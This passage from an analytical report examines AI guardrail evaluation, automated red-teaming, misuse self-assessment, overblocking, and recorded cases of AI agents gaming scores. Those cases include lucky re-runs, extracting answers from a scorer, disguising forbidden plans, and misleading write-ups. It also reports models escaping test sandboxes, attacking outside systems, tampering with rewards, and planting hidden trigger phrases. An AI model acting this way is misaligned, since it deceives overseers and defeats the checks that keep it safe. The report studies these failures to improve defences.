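The reduction in compute is the firmest result. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as using 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the older filters. If the older filters still added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

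The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the filter scored real requests but blocked none of them. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% from February 2025. However, their own figure for the older type of filter is 0.073%, so on a like-for-like basis refusals fell by about a third. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, which would make the rate of wrongful refusals lower than 0.05%. The trial can't show how attackers would respond to the filter, because it never blocked them.

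An average over all traffic can also hide a problem for one group of users. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the ordinary classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A chemist might therefore notice more refusals after a switch to the probe, even if the average user did not.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. If this system were exactly as easy to break as the older filters, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least this good. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare. Paid red-teaming may also be a poor test of security. None of the paid red-teamers found an attack that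 made the two-classifier system answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak that works may still give an attacker worse help than an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older filters affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The two drops differed so much that an attacker could probably find a method that reduces accuracy less.

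A filter also protects only the traffic it runs on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so it is hard to establish whether anyone took advantage of the gap. No accuracy test would have found the fault, and an optimiser working on a copy of the filter would also miss it because the copy is switched on.

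### An automated attacker that compares filters

The experts who broke the two-classifier system had automated tools, and Anthropic has since built one for its own use. Anthropic announced the tool, Anvil, in November 2026. It runs many copies of Claude in parallel against a guarded model, and each copy adapts its requests to the replies it receives.

Anthropic compared this system with the bug bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. On eight questions and three generations of filters, it beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that testers in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

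Anvil is a better attacker than these testers on average, but it misses some of the strategies they use. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies. Both sides had used 30 of them, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. The strategies that only Anvil had used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for those that only people had used. A developer who tuned a filter against Anvil alone could leave a third of the known strategies untested, so human red-teamers are still useful even if they rarely win a direct comparison.

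Anthropic also used Anvil to improve filters that prevent leaks of hidden reasoning. Anthropic's models work through problems in text that users do not normally see, and a competitor could use that text to train its own model. The researchers gave Anvil mathematics, science and programming tasks and graded how much of the reasoning it extracted. They counted a leak as substantial only if its completeness exceeded a set level.

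A full search against each new version of a filter took about a day, so the researchers assembled 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut the time to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. That is enough to guide incremental improvements, but because the filters are developed against these sessions, a fresh search by Anvil, which can look for new strategies, is a better final check.

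The researchers measured the filters in three ways: by replaying fixed attacks, by letting Anvil adapt, and by counting successful extractions in real traffic.

| Measure | Earlier filters | Later filters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same for Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
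| Extraction success in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The miss rate on fixed attacks fell by a factor of nearly 80. An adaptive attacker still succeeded and needed only three or four times as many requests. For Opus 5, attack success in real traffic fell by slightly more than half, so in this case the adaptive test was a better guide to the improvement in use than the fixed one. This agrees with the joint training experiments, where a protected model did well on a fixed test but badly against the newest attacker.

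The result for Fable 5.1 looks much better, but if there were only 30 attempts, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. A success rate in real traffic also covers only the attempts that the company recognises.

It is uncertain how much of the fall in real traffic was due to the filters. Anthropic made several other improvements to its defences in the same period and, according to 智东西, does not credit Anvil with the whole decline. Some attackers may also have moved to another company's service after finding this one harder to exploit. Randomly assigning accounts to the old or new filters during the same week would separate these causes. Leaving some accounts with a weaker filter would be hard to justify for biological weapons, but probably acceptable for leaked reasoning.

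In its cybersecurity tests, Anvil completed most of the hacking tasks with safeguards on, but it needed up to 28 times as many messages as with safeguards off. Tasks that took between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards took between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. The attack success rate does not reflect this slowdown, so the number of requests an attack requires is probably a more useful safety score for a strong filter.

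### Safeguards that get in the way of testing

Anvil uses Claude to attack Claude. When the attacking model's own safeguards were on, they blocked 97% of the test sessions, and 85% at the first request. The safeguards were working as intended, since a request to help break a filter looks much the same whether it comes from a safety researcher or a criminal.

Judges can run into the same difficulty. In the public contest of February 2025, Claude graded the contestants' answers and refused to grade about 1% of them, rising to about 10% on one question. Anthropic found that re-running the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions. In an automated search, though, the software might count a refusal to grade as a safe result. An optimiser could then raise its score by choosing guardrails that let through outputs so harmful that the judge refuses to grade them.

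One remedy is to test with models that have no safeguards, but this creates a new danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a faulty configuration had left the models connected to the internet. An attacker model without safeguards therefore needs a test environment it can't leave.

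A developer can test its filters much more thoroughly than most outsiders can. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers in the United States and Britain unprotected models and early versions of the company's safeguards. Other researchers have to attack the finished product with whatever tools they can get.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. These results independently support the pattern in Anthropic's own figures.

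### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anvil finds weaknesses by simulating misuse, whereas Anthropic has run self-assessment since June 2026 to look for misuse in real conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After Claude replies to a user, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and explains its assessment in one sentence.

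The assessments take little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier of the same size would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Users do not see the assessments. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, they don't block anything. Other filters do the blocking, in real time.

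Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, not the share of all misuse that self-assessment catches. If the stronger classifier found 80% of all harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of all harmful conversations, depending on how many it caught of those the classifier missed.

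A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, because it is 20 times the share of requests that the January 2026 filter refused for any reason. It is more tolerable when a false positive only joins a review queue, where reviewers can use the priority score to decide where to start.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped them improve their other classifiers. Self-assessment could improve a blocking filter by flagging conversations that the filter allowed. If a person confirms the harm, developers can train on the conversation as a real example of the filter's mistakes. Such examples come from actual users, so they are more representative than the requests that Claude writes from a constitution.

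The method has an obvious weakness, which is that the model grades a conversation it took part in. If a user has convinced Claude that a request is innocent, Claude may well repeat that view in its assessment. This is the most extreme form of the problem of related judges, and Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss users who deliberately try to evade it. But the assessment should improve with each new model, whereas a small separate classifier may fall behind the model it guards.

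### What overblocking costs

Anthropic deliberately made the filters strict when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the model had the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which the company had kept from general release. Requests that triggered a filter went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The question "What is protein?" triggered a filter the day after the launch, but no longer did a few days later. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that an immunologist triggered the filters with standard cancer terminology, and that Anthropic had expected the filters to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

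That is up to a hundred times January's 0.05% refusal rate, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of requests, and Fable's filters covered more subjects. Users also lose less when they get a weaker answer than when they get no answer.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the strict filters by arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without them. Users who fall back to Opus 5% of the time are better off than users who have only Opus. This is a fair reply to people who wanted the model without filters, but it does not help to choose a threshold, because the same argument would justify a filter that diverted half of all requests.

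The most serious published case of overblocking occurred the following month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests, which included real attack commands and malicious code.

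The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own computers, and completed an analysis in hours that would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face says that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, but notes that these measures blocked the defenders while the attacker was not bound by any usage policy.

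According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

An overall false-positive rate can hide harm to a small group of users. If a filter wrongly blocks 500 of 1,000,000 requests, the rate is 0.05% regardless of who sent them. When the blocked requests come from 500 different people, each rewords a question and carries on. When they come from five security teams that each send 100 requests during an attack, those teams can't use the model at all. Developers therefore have to measure false positives separately for groups whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and set a limit for each group. Unblocking these groups barely improves the overall rate, because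 they send so little of the traffic, so an optimiser that uses only that rate may leave them blocked.

Companies can also relax the filters for people they have checked. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer safeguards, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports. One tier covers incident response and the analysis of malicious software, the kind of work Hugging Face's staff were trying to do. This lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public without blocking every defender, but it helps only those who applied before an attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to set up a capable model on their own computers before they need it.

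## Recorded cases of gaming the score, and the risk of sabotage

Commercial filters have to withstand outsiders, but the AI agents that tune a guardrail work inside the developer's own systems and can undermine it too. Researchers have recorded many cases in which such agents raised a score in ways nobody intended. Most were minor, but they give some idea of which defences work. They are also relevant to a worse risk, that an optimiser might deliberately leave a guardrail weak.

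### Shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study

One of the most detailed records comes from Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave their agents a research problem instead of a guardrail. A small "teacher" model labels examples, often wrongly. The agents have to train a larger "student" model with the help of those labels, so that it does nearly as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The problem imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

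(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

In the main test, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' machines. The agents could send predictions to a separate server an unlimited number of times, and it returned a score each time.

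Across this test and two others, on mathematics and programming, the agents still found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- In the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- In the programming data, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right.
- They also wrote and ran tests on the programming solutions, which produced the labels without any help from the teacher or the student.
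- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for one question, left the others alone and checked whether the score went up.

The last trick works because an exact score reveals one answer per submission. The agents used it on the five questions they were least sure of, which takes about six submissions, one for the starting score and one for each question. On a test of 1,000 questions, five correct answers add at most half a percentage point of accuracy, but an agent with unlimited submissions can move on to the next five questions. Rounding the score to whole percentage points would hide the effect of most single-answer changes. CRISP, the prompt-tuning procedure described earlier, rounds its certification results for a similar reason.

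Limiting submissions helped little, probably because running the programming solutions or spotting a pattern in the data takes hardly any submissions. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the tricks only when it was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks reappeared.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones. Testing on harder, unfamiliar questions did not expose the shortcuts, because the patterns in the mathematics and programming data held there too. Wen and colleagues therefore based their main result on chat preferences, where shortcuts were hardest to find. They then applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on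 mathematics. So the 0.97 reflects a real improvement, though it is probably somewhat too high, since the agents could pick random seeds that happened to score well on the questions that produced it.

One method scored 0.78 in the small experiment but gave no clear gain at production scale. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the student's own preference between the two replies. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B", so the method may yet work at that scale. For now, the result is a reason not to assume that a gain on a small model will carry over to a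 product.

### Thirty-nine attempts to cheat

Chen and colleagues had their agents do actual safety training, so their records are closer to guardrail work. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. It took three forms, which overlap, so the counts add up to more than 39:

| What the agent did | Runs | Check before training | What limited the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ran the same method, hoping for a luckier score | 26 | None, since the code was legitimate | Final choice made on a hidden benchmark |
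| Wrote training data in the format of a benchmark | 10 | A monitor that reads the code for benchmark data | Several benchmarks of different kinds |
| Disguised a forbidden plan to get it approved | 8 | The same monitor, and another that compares the code with the agent's paper | Approval that covers only the exact code |

A review after each run detected all three forms. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agent's record in pieces, including its written reasoning, and rated how suspicious each piece was from 1 to 5. If any piece was rated 4 or higher, the run was flagged and Claude Opus 4.8 read the full record. One of the lucky re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, but its method already worked well and it did not become a reported result. No run of the other two kinds reached the top three.

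Opus 4.8 also powered the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so nearly every check depended on the same model. If Claude models don't regard some shortcut as cheating, it could pass every stage. The review also benefited from agents that wrote down what they were doing. One described its re-runs as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent that re-ran its method without comment would appear to be checking that a result holds up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

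The 2.4% is therefore the rate of detected cheating. If the review catches half of all cheating, the true rate is nearly 5%. A developer could measure the miss rate by planting known cheats in the records. A person, or a model from another company, could also read a random sample of the runs that the review cleared.

### Re-running for luck

Two thirds of the cheating runs were re-runs, and other teams have seen the same behaviour. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, whose post on the difficulty of studying automated runs is mentioned above, watched groups of four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard. In one run, the researcher in charge thought everything had gone well, but one agent had noticed that the score was noisy and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The team discovered this by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what its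 goal was.

In another run, which went much worse, AI judges gave the same essay 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents kept resubmitting the essay, which had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the team told them to try something new, they made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting. But their original instruction was to maximise the score. The task also fixed the essay's conclusion in advance, which the team thinks may have suggested that misrepresentation was acceptable.

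In the team's best run, the agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so the score could no longer separate good candidates from bad ones. The agents then designed harder tests of their own and used them to get a correct and useful result. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. This is only one task, but it suggests that developers should watch for the point at which a score stops being useful.

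Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a similar problem in work for the research group Epoch AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and gave each model 3,000 processor-hours. Neither came close. Both re-ran nearly identical training runs, and their records show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the re-runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed, so they would have misled a trusting reader without stating anything false.

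For guardrails, this is a reason to take the figures from a separate evaluator and never from the optimiser's own report. The developer can also fairly easily remove the incentive to re-run a method in the hope of a lucky score, by having the leaderboard show the average of all its runs. Agents could get round this by making trivial changes and calling the result a new method, so the developer should also retrain the finalists with fresh seeds before choosing one.

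### Models that work for the grader

Training itself may teach models to seek high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

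Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward. A model can hack out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Then

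grader gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when the grader prefers the opposite)

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points. Both copies have read about both styles, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the gap. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This belief had much less effect on an early version. The measure also seems to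 detect what it should, since a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

If a protected model of this kind recognises a safety test, it will behave well because the test rewards good behaviour, and its score will not measure how it behaves when it believes that nobody is grading. The optimiser may have the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Opus 4.8, the model behind Chen and colleagues' agents, showed signs of being aware of its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model must be aware of a grader to tailor its behaviour to it, but awareness alone does not show that it does so.

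*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of what happens when gaming the score goes unchecked. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, and tampered with its own reward. It also gave dangerous advice when a grader seemed to favour it. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers warn that normal behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem.

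Milder versions occur in ordinary training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers, much like the earlier hypothetical example of ever-longer warnings. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments that spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults that included opportunities to cheat.

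### Three causes of a misleading score

A weak guardrail can get a high score because the score is flawed, because the AI system optimising the guardrail is seeking reward, or because that system is sabotaging it. These causes call for different remedies, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

When the score is flawed, the optimiser does exactly what the developer asked. AlphaEvolve's probe became worse at catching known jailbreaks because its score did not measure this, and agents that optimised against HarmBench alone could score well by making the model refuse nearly everything. No agent broke a rule in either case. Researchers have repeatedly seen flawed scores cause such problems in guardrail work, and a better score removes the cause.

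Reward-seeking is harder to establish, because it concerns why an agent acts as it does. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents knew a rule and looked for a way round it, as a reward-seeker would. But an agent that takes "maximise the score" very literally might do the same. Researchers have observed the behaviour in safety training, but the clearest measurements of the underlying tendency come from other settings. Fixing one loophole leaves the tendency in place, as Wen and colleagues found when they patched theirs. Still, a reward-seeking optimiser will try to build a good guardrail if that is the only way to get a high score.

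A system sabotaging a guardrail would keep choosing changes that left the guardrail weak, even when better changes scored just as well. None of the recorded cases of gaming in guardrail work described here shows this. The evidence on sabotage comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to cheat, and it is mixed. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model read documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained on tasks where cheating worked. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic's Own Research Shows How AI Learns to Lie and Sabotage* (2026), in 12% of cases the model tried, without being told to, to sabotage code in ways that would make cheating and other misbehaviour harder to detect. Yet Qi and colleagues found no evidence of research sabotage in their model, despite its other misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*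 likewise reports a model that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned.

Whether a model goes from cheating to sabotage therefore seems to depend on how it is trained, and developers may be able to prevent that step. One method that worked in the earlier Anthropic experiment is "inoculation prompting", in which developers openly ask the model to cheat during training. Anthropic reports that a model trained this way on examples of cheating does not learn to cheat when nobody asks it to.

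Sabotage would be hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 training examples, and 20 of them teach the model to drop its refusals when a request contains a certain odd phrase. No ordinary test question contains the phrase, so the model would score well on the development set, on the holdout set and with every judge. A person who read 100 of the examples at random would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and would then have to recognise it as suspicious. Agents already have some of the necessary skill. In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, they worked on hidden triggers of this kind at the researchers' request, and found a way to make them survive random further training.

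### Whether hard-to-check work is safe to delegate

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that delegating safety work could go badly wrong even if no AI system ever tries to sabotage it. They mention sabotage but focus on the overall judgement a developer has to make before releasing a new model. They describe this judgement as an estimate of the probability that the model is not "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

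Nobody can measure that probability directly, since it would mean putting the model in a position to do serious harm and seeing what it did. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much they can infer from the results. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". It has no clear criterion of success, and people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Agents trained on such judgements learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers overlook.

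AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The filename would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully.

Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and makes every study fail, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too. In most sciences, later results would eventually expose the error, but here it might be discovered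 only after the company had released a dangerous model.

Some evidence suggests that agents handle open-ended work badly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents spent up to six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents' own AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on, and the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers. An agent that treated a worrying test result this way could list a guardrail's failure among the limitations in a safety report instead of fixing it.

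Chen and colleagues reply that measurable failures are a safer place to start. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a broader case for this order. He thinks people could automate much of the research that is easier to check, then use the results to make it safe to automate the remaining, conceptual research.

Wen and colleagues' experience partly supports this reply. Their task had a clear numerical score, but the agents still gamed it in several ways that no one had foreseen. However, the researchers knew the correct answers and could find out what had gone wrong. Fresh attacks can similarly expose a faulty jailbreak correction, and the developer can usually return to the previous version. This is a good reason to begin with jailbreak corrections, but it is little evidence about whether to trust agents with harder work later.

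The two kinds of work are also harder to separate than they sound. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Once agents design the safety scores as well, any flaw in a score will affect everything optimised against it. Chen and colleagues accept part of this. They list failures that no benchmark covers among the main ways their approach could fail, and suggest training models to predict such failures from those of earlier models. According to Transformer, Jan Leike conceded in January that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode".

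### How well the safeguards work

Isolated evaluation probably has the best evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues' review looked for agents that read hidden data or altered the scorer, and it confirmed other kinds of cases but neither of these. Wen and colleagues' server shows that even an isolated evaluator leaks answers if it returns exact scores often enough. Isolation can also fail. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic now recommends several layers of protection, including a monitor that can stop a run immediately.

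Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for workarounds. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks. A developer who demands zero successful attacks with no extra refusals may be setting an impossible task, and would do better to ask for the best achievable trade-off between the two.

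Limits on what the optimiser may change are good at preventing particular abuses. An agent that can't edit the scoring code can't rewrite its own result, and people have less to inspect when an agent may only supply training data, as with Claude Sonnet 5 in its work on Opus 4.8. But these limits don't fix weaknesses in the score itself. *Harmony Harness* restored its scoring files after every step, and one variant still gamed the scoring. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of a limit described here when they capped submissions, and the result was discouraging.

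Human approval has a mixed record. Owen and Bye discovered the inflated results because people checked each submission, but the researcher at Arcadia Impact did not notice that an agent was gaming the score. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty training environments in use for longer. The company has since tightened its rules for dismissing a warning.

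People also see only a tiny part of what agents do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000, while human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. Human approval at this scale depends on how well the monitors choose those cases. The monitors often rely on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised that reasoning in some training runs, which could teach a model to hide its intentions.

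Human approval would be most useful at a few points where a person has time to look properly: when the developer finalises the scoring method, when an agent asks for wider permissions, and before a new guardrail goes into use. Before approving a new guardrail, the reviewer should see the failed candidates and the raw replies as well as the optimiser's summary.

Staged release, giving a new guardrail to a small share of users first, has the least direct evidence. Testing before release is not enough. Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems. A limited release can quickly reveal common faults such as overblocking, but rare ones take much longer to appear. If a guardrail fails in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial with 10,000 conversations a day needs about 30 days for a 95% chance that the failure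 occurs at least once, and someone still has to notice it. A trigger phrase known only to an attacker might never appear during the trial. The developer therefore needs to keep the old guardrail ready so it can switch back if a fault appears months later.
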